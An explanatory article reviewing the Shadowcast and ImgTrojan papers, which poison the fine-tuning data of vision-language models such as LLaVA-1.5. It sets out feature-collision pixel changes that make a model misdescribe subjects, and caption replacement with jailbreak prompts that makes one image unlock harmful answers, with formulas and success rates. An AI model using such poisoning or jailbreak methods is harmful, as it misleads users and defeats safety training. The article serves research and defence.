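# ImgTrojan and Shadowcast: poisoning the training images of vision-language models

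## How can a few training images change what a vision-language model says?

ImgTrojan and Shadowcast are two data-poisoning attacks on vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text as input and answer in text. Data poisoning means placing chosen examples in a model's training data to change its later behaviour. Both attacks add image-text pairs to the data a developer uses to fine-tune a VLM, that is, to train an existing model further for a particular use. A model poisoned by Shadowcast misdescribes ordinary pictures to ordinary users. For example, it may mistake a photograph of Donald Trump for one of Joe Biden. When a user shows one particular ordinary picture to a model poisoned by ImgTrojan, the model answers harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse.

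Xu, Yao and colleagues described their attack in *Shadowcast* in February 2024 and presented the work at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. The team was led from the University of Maryland and included researchers at Salesforce, Apple and other institutions. A month later, Tao, Zhong and colleagues described theirs in *ImgTrojan*, which appeared in April 2025 at NAACL, a computational linguistics conference. All five worked at the University of Hong Kong. Both teams ran most of their experiments on LLaVA-1.5, an open VLM from 2023 whose design explains much of why the attacks work.

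### The parts of a VLM and how developers train them

LLaVA-1.5 consists of a vision encoder, a connecting layer and a language model. The vision encoder turns an image into a list of numbers, called features. It comes from CLIP, an earlier model that learned to match images with captions. The language model is Vicuna, with 7 or 13 billion parameters. Vicuna cannot process CLIP's features directly, so the connecting layer converts them into vectors of the kind it uses for words. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced the original LLaVA, in which this layer was a single matrix *W*. If *Z* stands for the encoder's features, the language model receives *H = W · Z* and processes *H* in one sequence with the words of the user's question. *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced version 1.5, which replaced the matrix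 with a small two-layer network.

Training usually has two stages. In the alignment stage, the developer freezes the vision encoder and the language model, so their parameters do not change, and trains only the connecting layer on images with captions. LLaVA-1.5 used 558,000 such samples. In the second stage, visual instruction tuning, the developer trains the connecting layer and the language model together on images paired with instructions and good answers. LLaVA-1.5 used 665,000 samples for this stage. The vision encoder stays frozen in both stages.

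In both stages the training raises the probability of the reference answer, given the image and the instruction:

*p(answer | image, instruction) = ∏ᵢ p(xᵢ | image, instruction, x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)*

where *x₁, x₂* and so on are the answer's tokens, the words or pieces of words that the model produces one at a time. Nothing in this formula tests whether the answer is true of the image. If the data pair a picture with a false description, or with text that has nothing to do with it, training pushes the model towards that text just as it would towards a correct caption.

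The frozen encoder also helps the attacker, because anyone with a copy of it can compute before training which features the language model will receive for a given picture. Shadowcast depends on this. A picture will also produce the same features when a user uploads it later as it did during training, which helps ImgTrojan. In *A Survey of Safety on Large Vision-Language Models*, Ye, Rong and colleagues (2025) list freezing the encoder as a weakness of common practice, because the encoder then gets no safety training. They add that fine-tuning can also weaken the language model's existing safety training.

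LLaVA-1.5 is a small, old model, far behind the VLMs that people use in late 2026. Researchers still use it because its training data and code are public, so others can repeat the whole process and easily check and compare results. *Visual Instruction Tuning Aligns Modalities through Abstraction* (2026) includes it for that reason.

### Poisoning, backdoors and labels

Many attacks on VLMs happen at the time of use and leave the model unchanged. The attacker types a jailbreak prompt, a text written to make a model answer requests it would otherwise refuse, or uploads an image whose pixels a computer has tuned for the same purpose. These attacks work only on inputs the attacker has shaped, so, as Xu and colleagues point out, they don't affect the great majority of people, who use these models for harmless purposes. Poisoning alters the model's parameters, so it can affect everyone who uses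 the model afterwards, including people who ask ordinary questions about ordinary photographs.

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a model learns in training, and a trigger is the input that sets it off. The model behaves normally without the trigger, so ordinary testing tends to miss the backdoor. ImgTrojan fits this description because its trigger is the poisoned picture itself. Shadowcast fits it less well, since the model goes wrong on any picture of the chosen subject, including pictures the attacker had nothing to do with. Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, accordingly classify Shadowcast as data poisoning. ImgTrojan is the only one of the 65 works in their main comparison that they place in two families, poisoning attacks and jailbreaks. *EntropyScan* (2026), a study of how to detect poisoned models, instead treats both attacks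 as backdoors.

Researchers also call a poisoned image-text pair clean-label if the text appears to a human to match the image, and dirty-label if it plainly doesn't. Shadowcast uses clean-label pairs, in which the attacker has altered the image too faintly for a person to notice. ImgTrojan uses dirty-label pairs, leaving the image untouched and replacing its caption with a jailbreak prompt. Shadowcast argues that clean-label poisoning matters most in fine-tuning, because developers choose fine-tuning data more carefully than the raw web data used in earlier training. ImgTrojan assumes that developers won't filter their data thoroughly because doing so takes too much computation. This assumption is more plausible for a web-scale collection than for a set of ten thousand captions.

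### How an outsider gets pairs into a training set

Most poisoning research assumes that the attacker's examples are already in the data. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) studied how an attacker could get them there. They examined ten large image collections, most of which pair web images with captions. The publisher of such a collection usually distributes a list of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images from those addresses. If a domain on the list expires, whoever buys it can serve any image from the old address, and everyone who downloads the collection from then on receives the substitute. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the publisher and the later user see different content at the same address.

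In 2023 an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or some 40,000 of its roughly 400 million images, by buying expired domains for $60. Carlini and colleagues bought a few of these domains, served no images from them, and logged the requests. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They also simulated an attack by replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the data, in their own copy of LAION-400M. A CLIP-type model trained on this copy misclassified a chosen image as the attacker intended in 60% of cases.

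The same paper describes frontrunning, an attack suited to sources that anyone can edit. Wikipedia publishes snapshots of its articles on a predictable schedule, so an attacker can make a malicious edit just before the snapshot reaches a given page. Volunteers may revert the edit minutes later, but it remains in the snapshot.

Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that anyone had used split-view poisoning and found none. The one suspicious domain belonged to a speculator who served advertisements. After the researchers warned the maintainers, six of the ten collections adopted integrity checks, which let a user tell whether an image has changed since it was collected.

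A split-view attacker controls the images but not the captions, so split-view poisoning doesn't suit ImgTrojan, which needs to replace captions. Shadowcast could in principle use web addresses whose existing captions already name the right subject, but Xu and colleagues warn that the poison can be much weaker if the captions don't state the subject clearly. Tao and colleagues raise the possibility that an attacker could post new pages with both images and captions and hope that a crawler picks them up. But those pairs would end up in a general web collection, and both attacks target the smaller datasets that developers use for visual instruction tuning.

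Attackers are more likely to poison those datasets by sharing data publicly. Developers assemble instruction data from many sources, including public repositories where volunteers upload datasets, and an uploader controls both the images and the text. Tao and colleagues describe this as easy. *CBV* (2026), a later clean-label attack on VLMs, assumes the same scenario, in which the attacker publishes a whole poisoned dataset and waits for someone to download it. *ImgTrojan* and *Shadowcast* each poisoned their own copy of the data in the laboratory, and neither tested this route on a real public dataset. It is therefore plausible but untested that a dataset uploaded this way would end up in a developer's training run.

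### Poison count and poison rate

An attack's poison count is the number of poisoned examples, and its poison rate is their share of the training set. Shadowcast's best-known figure is 50 poisoned pairs added to 3,500 clean ones, a rate of about 1.4%. Among LLaVA-1.5's 665,000 instruction samples, the same 50 pairs would make up less than 0.01%. They might still be enough if the attack's success depends on the count, but if it depends on the rate, the attacker would need about 9,500 pairs.

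For ImgTrojan, too, the count of poisoned images is safer to quote than the percentage. Tao and colleagues print a rate of "0.01%" for 92 poisoned images in a training set of 9,198, but the correct rate is 1%. For their smallest case, a single image, they print 0.0001%, but the correct rate is about 0.01%.

The best evidence on whether the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the training data comes from text-only models. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The larger models trained on proportionally more text, so at the standard setting the largest trained on over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each document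 taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

The backdoor failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size tested. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and only 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's, yet the attack worked about equally well on both.

Souly and colleagues then tested fine-tuning, which is closer to the setting of ImgTrojan and Shadowcast. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open language model from Meta, to comply with harmful requests when a trigger phrase followed them and to refuse otherwise. They measured the attack success rate, the share of test cases in which the model gives the response the attacker wanted. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to this rate, while the number of poisoned examples mattered far more. GPT-3.5-turbo,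 fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service, behaved the same way.

None of these models took images, so the figure of 250 does not carry over to VLMs. In its account of the study, Anthropic also cautions that the pattern may not hold for larger models or for behaviour more complex than producing gibberish, such as bypassing safety guardrails. The study did test guardrail bypassing, but only in the fine-tuning runs, not in the 72 models trained from scratch.

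The evidence from image-text models is thinner and more mixed. *ToxicTextCLIP* (2025), a study of poisoned captions in CLIP training, kept the poison rate fixed and enlarged the dataset. Success rose quickly once there were enough poisoned samples and then levelled off, as one would expect if the count matters. But CLIP matches images with text and does not write answers. *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* (2026) reports that three standard backdoors triggered by a visual pattern failed completely on LLaVA-7B at a poison rate of 0.1%. *BackdoorVLM* (2025) reports image triggers that did poorly on LLaVA-1.5 at a rate of 1% but succeeded reliably at about 5%.

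So a few images are not always enough. This may be partly because of what the model has to learn. To respond to a pattern on any photograph, it must learn a general rule, whereas in ImgTrojan it memorises a response to particular pictures, and in Shadowcast it learns to link a false description to one subject.

### The two attacks side by side

The attacks also differ in what the attacker must know about the victim's model. An attack is white-box if the attacker has the model's full internals, grey-box if the attacker has part of them, and black-box if the attacker has none. Shadowcast's main version is grey-box because the attacker needs the victim's vision encoder. That requirement is easy to meet if the developer uses a public encoder such as CLIP. Xu and colleagues also tested a black-box version, in which the attacker prepares the images with a different open model.

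| | Shadowcast | ImgTrojan |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Make the model describe one subject as another | Make the model answer harmful requests |
| Who is affected | Ordinary users who ask about a picture of that subject | A user who wants harmful answers and has the poisoned picture |
| What the attacker alters | Pixels, too slightly to see; the text matches the visible image | Captions, replaced by a jailbreak prompt; the pixels stay as they were |
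| Kind of poison | Clean-label | Dirty-label |
| Trigger | None beyond the subject itself | The exact picture used in training |
| What the attacker must know | The victim's vision encoder, or a different open VLM as a stand-in | No model internals, but a jailbreak prompt that works on the model as text |

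## How does Shadowcast make a model misdescribe ordinary pictures?

Shadowcast exploits the difference between what a person sees in a picture and the features a vision encoder computes from it. The attacker alters photographs of Joe Biden so that they still look like Biden to a person but produce nearly the same features as photographs of Donald Trump. A VLM that trains on these photographs, with truthful captions about Biden, learns to link Trump's features with Biden's name. Xu and colleagues call the real subject of a user's picture, here Trump, the original concept, and the subject the poisoned model describes instead, here Biden, the destination concept.

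### Making a poisoned pair

The attacker starts with ordinary photographs of both men. Xu and colleagues collected more than 500 pictures of each subject through Google's image search, discarded poor or irrelevant ones by hand, and kept about 200 for making poison and another 200 for testing. They had LLaVA-1.5 describe each Biden photograph in detail. These captions may mention a man in a suit without naming him, so they had a language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, rewrite them with an instruction to mention "Joe Biden". One of the finished captions describes President Biden, in a suit and tie, giving a speech from a podium.

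The attacker then alters the photograph by solving this problem:

*min ‖F(x_p) − F(x_o)‖₂ subject to ‖x_p − x_d‖_∞ ≤ 8/255*

Here *x_d* is the clean Biden photograph, *x_o* is a Trump photograph picked at random, and *x_p* is the altered Biden photograph that goes into the training set. *F* is the vision encoder, so *F(x_p)* and *F(x_o)* are lists of features. The attacker minimises the first expression, which is the Euclidean distance between these lists. The second expression limits *‖x_p − x_d‖_∞*, the largest change to any colour value in any pixel, to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

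A computer solves the problem by projected gradient descent. At each step, it calculates how a small change in each colour value would affect the distance, nudges the values in the directions that reduce the distance, and pulls back any value that passes the limit. Each change is small, but the computer can adjust all of a picture's hundreds of thousands of colour values together. Xu and colleagues ran 2,000 steps per picture, which took about 86 seconds on one workstation graphics card. At that speed, 50 poisoned pictures take a little over an hour.

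Xu and colleagues describe the altered pictures as visually indistinguishable from the clean ones and print examples side by side, but they did not test whether other people could spot the altered ones. *CBV* disputes the description with a comparison in which Shadowcast's pictures have visible noise. That comparison isn't neutral either, since *CBV* promotes its own rival attack as more natural-looking. *CBV* also uses a narrower definition of clean-label, under which the attacker may not change the text. Shadowcast doesn't meet that definition because the attacker writes new captions, even though the captions are true.

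### Why the model learns the wrong name

The language model receives an image only as features, so fine-tuning on a poisoned pair makes it more likely to produce the text about Biden when given *F(x_p)*. Because *F(x_p)* is close to *F(x_o)*, this has much the same effect as training on the Trump photograph with a caption that calls him Biden.

The attack also has to work on photographs of Trump that the attacker never had. Each poisoned picture imitates a randomly chosen photograph of Trump, so the most consistent pattern across 50 of them is the features that photographs of Trump share. Training links those features to Biden's name, and a user's new photograph of Trump will usually contain them too.

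All this depends on *F* staying the same. If training also changed the encoder, it could pull the features of the altered Biden picture away from those of the Trump picture, and the false link would weaken. Earlier work on image classifiers shows this happening. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, introduced the technique that Shadowcast adapts, called feature collision. Tom Goldstein of the University of Maryland co-authored both papers. The 2018 attack makes a classifier put one chosen test picture *t* in the wrong class. It starts from a base picture *b* that really belongs to that class, and computes the poison *p* as

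*p = argminₓ ‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²*

where *f* gives the features and *β* sets how closely the poison must resemble *b*. Shadowcast replaces the second term with a fixed limit on pixel changes, a class label with a written description, and the single target picture with a whole subject.

In their first experiment, Shafahi and colleagues froze all but the last layer of a network and retrained that layer to tell dogs from fish. Adding one poisoned picture to the training set made the network misclassify the target picture in all 1,099 trials. The last layer separates the two classes by a boundary in the space of features. If the target is a fish, the poison is a picture of a dog, labeled "dog", whose features lie close to those of the fish. Training rotated the boundary by 23 degrees on average to classify the poison correctly, which put the target on the wrong side too. The researchers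 caution against expecting 100% success in general, because their last layer had more adjustable weights than there were training pictures, which let it fit every picture, including the poison.

They then trained every layer of a smaller network, and a single poison no longer worked. The early layers changed so that the poison's features returned to those of its own class, while the target stayed where it was and the boundary hardly moved. The attack now needed about 50 poisons, each watermarked with a faint copy of the target, and even then it worked at most 60% of the time. Visual instruction tuning usually resembles the first experiment more closely, because the developer freezes the encoder. Training the encoder as well might weaken Shadowcast, but Xu and colleagues did not try this.

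### Politicians and warning lights

Xu and colleagues tested Shadowcast on four tasks. Two are Label Attacks, which swap one name for another, so the model identifies Trump as Biden and a car's check-engine light as a low-fuel light. The other two are Persuasion Attacks, which replace a judgement with an argument for its opposite, such as that junk food is healthy or that video games are good for children's physical health.

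For its main experiments, Shadowcast fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5 on 3,500 detailed image descriptions that had been used to instruction-tune another VLM, MiniGPT-4. It added between 5 and 200 poisoned pairs and trained for a single pass through the data, in batches of 128. With 50 poisoned pairs, that is only about 28 updates, with fewer than two poisoned pairs in an average batch. It then tested each poisoned model with questions about 200 new pictures of the original concept.

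For the Label Attacks, an answer counted as a success if it named the destination concept and not the original one. With 30 poisoned pairs, the attack succeeded more than 60% of the time. With 50, it succeeded on over 95% of the Trump photographs and over 80% of the engine lights. In one example, the poisoned model's output advises the owner of a car with an engine fault to refuel soon. Rewording the question made little difference.

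The poisoned models scored about as well as clean ones on two standard tests: VizWiz, which uses questions that blind people asked about their own photographs, and GQA, which tests reasoning about everyday scenes. A developer who ran only these tests would see nothing wrong. Neither test would show whether the model had also begun to call other politicians Biden. Xu and colleagues also don't report a run with the same Biden pairs but unaltered pixels, which would separate the effect of the matched features from the effect of repeating Biden's name 50 times.

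### Junk food and video games

For the Persuasion Attacks, the captions have to include an argument as well as a name. Xu and colleagues told GPT-3.5-turbo to rewrite descriptions of salads and fruit so that they mentioned healthy food, explained why it was healthy and, where appropriate, listed protein, fibre and vitamins. The "junk food" pictures were all of hamburgers, many with fries. At test time, the researchers asked the poisoned model whether the food in such a picture was healthy.

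GPT-3.5-turbo judged whether each answer agreed with the attacker's message. Human raters gave the same verdict 99% of the time on 270 answers per task, so it seems reliable for this narrow question. Xu and colleagues describe the attack as effective on both tasks and plot the success rates, but don't state them in the text.

LLaVA-1.5 trained only on clean data already described video games as good for physical health in about half of the test pictures, so the effect of poisoning should be measured against that baseline. If a poisoned model gave that description for 80% of the pictures, for example, the attack would account for only about 30 percentage points. Xu and colleagues treat the clean model's split as a neutral starting point that Shadowcast then shifted. The junk-food task gives clearer evidence of a reversal, because in the printed examples the clean model calls burgers and fries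 unhealthy and the poisoned model calls them healthy.

In two of those examples, the poisoned models justify their new answers by describing things that are not in the picture, rather than by arguing for what it shows. Asked about a hamburger and fries, one model praises the fresh vegetables, "including broccoli", although the picture contains no broccoli. Asked about a girl playing a video game, another says she is playing with a toy car, which develops her motor skills. Only one of the four printed examples argues for what is actually shown, recommending video games for reflexes and as a "fun and engaging way to exercise". A user who can see the burger may well notice that the broccoli is missing, so this kind of error could be less persuasive than a plausible argument about the real meal. It might do more harm to someone who cannot see the picture and relies on the model's description.

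The human study suggests that the poisoned answers are fluent and mostly on topic, but it did not test whether they change anyone's mind. Eleven participants completed 18 surveys, each with 30 answers from a clean or poisoned model. They rated how coherent each answer was without looking at the picture, then how relevant it was to the picture. The instructions told them to ignore whether the answer was factually right about the attacker's chosen concept, such as healthiness. They also knew that the study was about data poisoning, and they knew what the attacker wanted the model to say. Coherence ratings stayed high after poisoning. Relevance ratings fell slightly for junk food, which is consistent with the model describing vegetables that weren't in the picture. Xu and colleagues conclude that the poisoned answers subtly shift users' perceptions, but they never asked participants what they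 believed about the food or the games before and after reading.

### Poison made with a different model

In the black-box version of Shadowcast, poison made with one encoder has to work on another, which is a known difficulty for feature collision. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019) describes the technique as reliable when the attacker has the victim's own network. But different networks compute different features, so two pictures that collide in one may be far apart in another.

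Xu and colleagues made poison with two other open VLMs, InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-v2, and trained LLaVA-1.5 on it. The attack was weaker but generally still worked. Success rose steadily as they added poison, except with junk-food pictures made with MiniGPT-v2. Even that combination sometimes worked, and it produced the paper's opening example, in which LLaVA-1.5 describes a burger and fries as fresh vegetables. The researchers suggest that the poison transfers between models, like other adversarial images, because separately trained vision models tend to be sensitive to similar small changes.

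Shadowcast also tests the attack on MiniGPT-v2. When the poison was made with MiniGPT-v2, 50 poisoned pairs were enough for a success rate above 50% on all four tasks. Poison made with LLaVA-1.5 was again less effective but still had an effect. The attack therefore probably doesn't depend on a peculiarity of LLaVA-1.5. However, both target models date from 2023 and have 7 billion parameters, and the experiments trained both on the same few thousand descriptions.

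### A weaker result in preference training

Developers often follow instruction tuning with preference training, in which the model learns from pairs of answers instead of single good ones. Jian and Yang (2026), in *DPOison-VL*, tested whether feature collision works there. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method in which each training example has an image, a question, a preferred answer *y⁺* and a rejected answer *y⁻*. DPO minimises

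*−log σ(β · m)*, with *m = log[π(y⁺)/π_ref(y⁺)] − log[π(y⁻)/π_ref(y⁻)]*

where *π* is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, *π_ref* is the probability from a frozen copy of the starting model, *σ* is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and *β* is a scaling constant. The loss falls as the model comes to favour the preferred answer more strongly than the frozen copy does.

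Jian and Yang attacked Qwen3-VL-2B, a much newer open VLM from Alibaba. The clean data contained 12,283 preference pairs. They reused Shadowcast's photographs of Trump and Biden and added two tasks about colour. In a poisoned example, the picture is an altered photograph of Biden, the preferred answer names Biden and the rejected one names Trump, so the preference looks correct to a human reviewer.

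Their own attack keeps Shadowcast's limit of 8/255 but does not try to match features. It calculates how each poisoned pair will change the model's parameters. Let *T* be the average margin by which the model favours the true answer over the false one on real pictures of Trump. After one small training step,

*T(new) ≈ T(old) − η⟨g_t, g_c + g_p⟩*

where *η* is the learning rate, *g_t* is the gradient of *T*, and *g_c* and *g_p* are the gradients of the training loss on the clean and the poisoned pairs. The angle brackets measure how far two gradients point the same way. The attacker can't affect *g_c*, so the attack adjusts the pixels until *g_p* lines up with *g_t*, which pushes the margin down. It then keeps the poisoned pairs that should push it down furthest. This needs the full weights of the starting model, not just its vision encoder.

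| False answer | Poison rate | Random pixel changes | Feature collision | Swapped preferences | DPOison-VL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trump is Biden | 2% | 2.5% | 12.5% | 83.8% | 79.8% |
| Red car is blue | 5% | 0.0% | 1.8% | 64.0% | 66.5% |
| Red traffic light is green | 2% | 1.0% | 2.2% | 98.5% | 98.0% |

Feature collision did little better than random noise on the colour tasks. On Trump and Biden it succeeded 12.5% of the time with roughly 245 poisoned pairs, about five times as many as Shadowcast had needed to pass 95% on LLaVA-1.5. Jian and Yang attribute this to preference training, where the meaning of a whole answer matters and not just a class label. But Shadowcast had already succeeded with whole descriptions, and the swapped-preference comparison suggests another explanation. There, the researchers marked the false answer as the preferred one for real photographs of Trump, which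 worked 83.8% of the time. If feature collision had made the altered Biden pictures equivalent to Trump pictures inside the model, it should have had a similar effect. So the pixel changes may not have brought the pictures' features close enough together in this newer model, or training may have separated them again.

Running Shadowcast on Qwen3-VL with ordinary instruction tuning would decide between these explanations, but nobody has published that experiment. Jian and Yang changed the model, the data and the training method at once, and they ran feature collision as a baseline for their own attack. Their result therefore doesn't refute the original finding on LLaVA-1.5, but it does mean that the figure of 50 poisons can't be assumed to hold for newer models or for preference training.

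Other methods can still achieve Shadowcast's goals. On its junk-food task, Jian and Yang reached a 97.0% success rate with Qwen3-VL-2B at a poison rate of 2%. They also trained three other models on pictures made for Qwen3-VL-2B, and success ranged from 12.5% to 59.0% across models and tasks. With unaltered pixels, the same preference pairs produced the false answer in at most 0.5% of cases. In preference training, at least, almost all of the effect comes from the pixel changes, not from repeating Biden's name.

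Altering a picture's features can also protect the person in it. *DP2-VL* (Miao, Jia and colleagues, 2026) changes private photographs within the same pixel limit, so that a VLM fine-tuned on them without permission fails to learn whom they show. The fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5's success rate at identifying people in new photographs fell from 94.00% to 2.14% when every training photograph was protected, but only to 50.69% when a fifth were unprotected.

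## How does ImgTrojan turn an ordinary picture into a jailbreak?

ImgTrojan replaces a picture's caption with a jailbreak prompt, so a VLM trained on the pair learns to give the prompt as the picture's description. Anyone who has the picture can then make the model produce the prompt without typing it, after which the model may answer harmful requests.

### Two turns of conversation

The reference answer for a poisoned pair is the jailbreak prompt *J*, so fine-tuning raises

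*p(J | image, "describe this image")*

The model only has to memorise a text and link it to one picture, so the attacker doesn't need to supply any harmful requests or answers to them.

The attack then takes two turns. In the first, the user uploads the picture and asks for a description, and the model replies with *J*. In the second, the user makes the harmful request. The model bases each reply on the whole conversation, so *J* influences its answer much as if the user had typed it. Tao and colleagues conclude that success depends on how well *J* works as plain text and how faithfully the model reproduces it.

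ImgTrojan took popular jailbreak prompts from a public website that collected them, and checked that they worked on the target model when typed. The main experiments use two of these prompts. AntiGPT tells the model to play a version of itself that behaves the opposite way from usual. Hypothetical response asks for an answer from the viewpoint of a fictional character.

ImgTrojan hides a jailbreak prompt in a picture because a provider can filter such prompts out of what users type. The user's own messages contain no jailbreak prompt, but the model's first reply does, so a filter that also checked replies might catch it.

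### One picture worked with one of two prompts

Tao and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5 on pictures paired with detailed captions by OpenAI's GPT-4V. They used 9,198 pairs for training and kept 1,023 for testing. In separate runs they replaced the captions of 92, 9, 5 or 1 randomly chosen pictures with one of the prompts. They paired every picture with four slightly different requests for a description, so the model saw each picture four times in each pass through the data.

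To measure success, the researchers showed the model the poisoned pictures, made harmful requests, and had GPT-3.5-turbo label each answer "Harmful" or "Safe" according to written guidelines. Its labels matched human judgement in about 91% of the answers they checked. They later repeated the scoring with Llama Guard 3, an open model from Meta for detecting unsafe text. The table gives the success rates for the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5.

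| Poisoned pictures | AntiGPT, GPT-3.5 as judge | AntiGPT, Llama Guard as judge | Hypothetical response, GPT-3.5 as judge | Hypothetical response, Llama Guard as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 92 | 83.5% | 44.6% | 28.1% | 23.0% |
| 9 | 61.4% | 60.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 5 | 62.5% | 68.0% | 8.3% | 4.0% |
| 1 | 60.0% | 80.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The paper's subtitle, *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models with ONE Image*, is based on the 60.0% in the bottom row, which applies only to the AntiGPT prompt. With the hypothetical response prompt, neither one nor nine poisoned pictures produced any harmful answers.

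Tao and colleagues describe the one-picture result as an increase of 51.2 percentage points over the 8.8% success rate of a model fine-tuned on the same data without poison. The original LLaVA-1.5, asked directly, gave harmful answers 21.6% of the time, so the increase over that model is 38.4 points. The model fine-tuned without poison is the fairer comparison because it differs from the poisoned one only in the poison.

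Poisoning did little damage to the model's descriptions of other pictures. Tao and colleagues compared these descriptions with the original captions using BLEU and CIDEr, two standard measures of overlap between texts. A model trained with 92 AntiGPT pictures scored 6.77 on BLEU and 7.13 on CIDEr, against 6.81 and 6.91 for the clean model. The hypothetical-response model did somewhat worse, at 6.47 and 5.67.

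### How many answers lie behind the percentages

Tao and colleagues don't state how many answers they scored in each run, but the percentages are consistent with about five per poisoned picture. With one picture, 60% would be three harmful answers out of five and 80% would be four, so the two judges may have disagreed about only one answer. Three out of five is compatible with a true success rate from about 15% to 95%. The 0% for hypothetical response with one picture is just as uncertain, but the 0% with nine pictures, or about 45 answers, is much more certain.

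The choice of judge matters most in the run with 92 pictures, which has far more data, about 460 answers. Replacing GPT-3.5-turbo with Llama Guard lowers the AntiGPT rate from 83.5% to 44.6%. If both models rated the same answers, they disagreed on at least about 39% of them. Tao and colleagues report a "relatively high consistency" between the judges, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.75 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), which is hard to reconcile with such a gap in the paper's main result.

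The attack still works when judged by Llama Guard, the stricter judge. Llama Guard also rated far fewer of the original model's answers to direct requests as harmful, 0.9% compared with 21.6% for GPT-3.5-turbo. Over these baselines, ImgTrojan with 92 AntiGPT pictures raises the rate of harmful answers by about 62 percentage points according to GPT-3.5-turbo and about 44 according to Llama Guard.

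Judges often disagree. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025) compared common judges on four models derived from Mistral 7B and found that the differences between judges varied from model to model. It recommends publishing results from several judges. Tao and colleagues did so in an appendix, but their main figures use GPT-3.5-turbo as the only judge.

The choice of test requests also affects the percentages. Tao and colleagues kept a harmful request only if at least one of their baseline methods could already get LLaVA-1.5 to answer it. The percentages would probably be lower for an unselected list, and they can't show whether ImgTrojan gets answers that none of those baselines could.

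### The picture against the typed prompt

An attacker with a working jailbreak prompt could type it instead of using an image. On the unpoisoned 7-billion-parameter model, the typed AntiGPT prompt succeeded 48.6% of the time, and the typed hypothetical response prompt succeeded 69.2% of the time. Tao and colleagues treat these rates as an upper bound for ImgTrojan, because an image may not fully convey the prompt.

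Hypothetical response reaches only 28.1%, well under its bound. AntiGPT exceeds its bound by 35 points, which ImgTrojan reports but does not explain. That excess shrinks to 5 points when Llama Guard is the judge, with the picture at 44.6% and the typed prompt at 39.6%. The picture therefore works at least about as well as typing for AntiGPT, but an attacker using hypothetical response would do much better to type the prompt, unless a filter blocks it.

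ImgTrojan did better than two other attacks that use an image. Writing the prompt on a blank canvas for the model to read succeeded about 20% of the time with either prompt. Tuning an image's pixels to make the model more willing to answer harmful requests also succeeded 20% of the time. Neither attack did better than asking LLaVA-1.5 directly.

The first turn of the conversation is essential. When the user showed the picture and made the harmful request in the same turn, the success rate fell from 83.5% to 20.3% for AntiGPT and from 28.1% to 0.4% for hypothetical response. This is good evidence for the proposed mechanism, since it suggests that most of the effect comes after the model has written the prompt into the conversation and that the picture alone does not make the model much more compliant.

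### Weaker results on other models

On the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, nine poisoned pictures gave success rates of 27.3% for AntiGPT and 22.2% for hypothetical response. With Llama Guard as judge, these rates fall to 8.9% and 15.6%. The AntiGPT pictures were much less effective than on the smaller model, where nine of them had reached 61.4%. The larger model was not harder to jailbreak in general, since typing the AntiGPT prompt worked 85.7% of the time by GPT-3.5-turbo's labels. The hypothetical response pictures were more effective on the larger model, as their success rate on the smaller one was 0%.

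The third model was Qwen-VL-Chat, an Alibaba model of about 7 billion parameters whose developers had trained it on human preferences to behave safely. For each jailbreak prompt, Tao and colleagues chose a separate set of harmful requests on which the typed prompt always succeeded, so that any failures would come from the picture and not from a weak prompt. At a poison rate of 1%, ImgTrojan succeeded 23.1% of the time with AntiGPT and 30.1% with hypothetical response, compared with 11.3% for direct requests. Both pictures were less than a third as effective as the typed prompts.

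Tao and colleagues suggest that Qwen's conversation format is responsible. It puts special markers around each speaker's turn, which may help the model distinguish a user's prompt from one it wrote itself, so instructions in its own earlier reply might carry less weight. One could test this by inserting the jailbreak prompt into an earlier reply of an unpoisoned Qwen-VL-Chat, without a picture, but they report no such test. The poisoned model might also have reproduced the prompt less accurately.

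### Which layers learn the association

In the main experiments, fine-tuning changed both the connecting layer and the whole language model. To find out where the link between picture and prompt forms, Tao and colleagues repeated the attack with 92 poisoned pictures and trained only one part at a time.

| Part that training could change | AntiGPT | Hypothetical response |
|---|---|---|
| Connecting layer and whole language model | 83.5% | 28.1% |
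| Connecting layer only | 22.3% | 8.8% |
| First four layers of the language model | 44.7% | 14.3% |
| Middle four layers | 65.2% | 62.7% |
| Last four layers | 44.9% | 31.6% |

Training only the connecting layer, which translates image features into word-like vectors, achieved little. Tao and colleagues conclude that the association forms inside the language model, especially in its middle and last layers. The evidence is fairly good for the middle layers, but for the last layers it rests on the hypothetical response prompt. With the AntiGPT prompt, training the last layers worked no better than training the first four.

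The experiment shows only where the association can form when the rest of the model is frozen. A model trained as a whole may spread it over many layers. The connecting layer also has far fewer parameters than four layers of a language model, so it may have too little room to store a link to a long text. With hypothetical response, training only the middle four layers worked more than twice as well as training everything, and this result remains unexplained.

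### Does poisoning open the model to other jailbreaks?

Poisoning might also make a model easier to jailbreak by other means. To test this, Tao and colleagues attacked two models, each poisoned with 92 pictures, with typed prompts, prompts written on a canvas, and images with tuned pixels.

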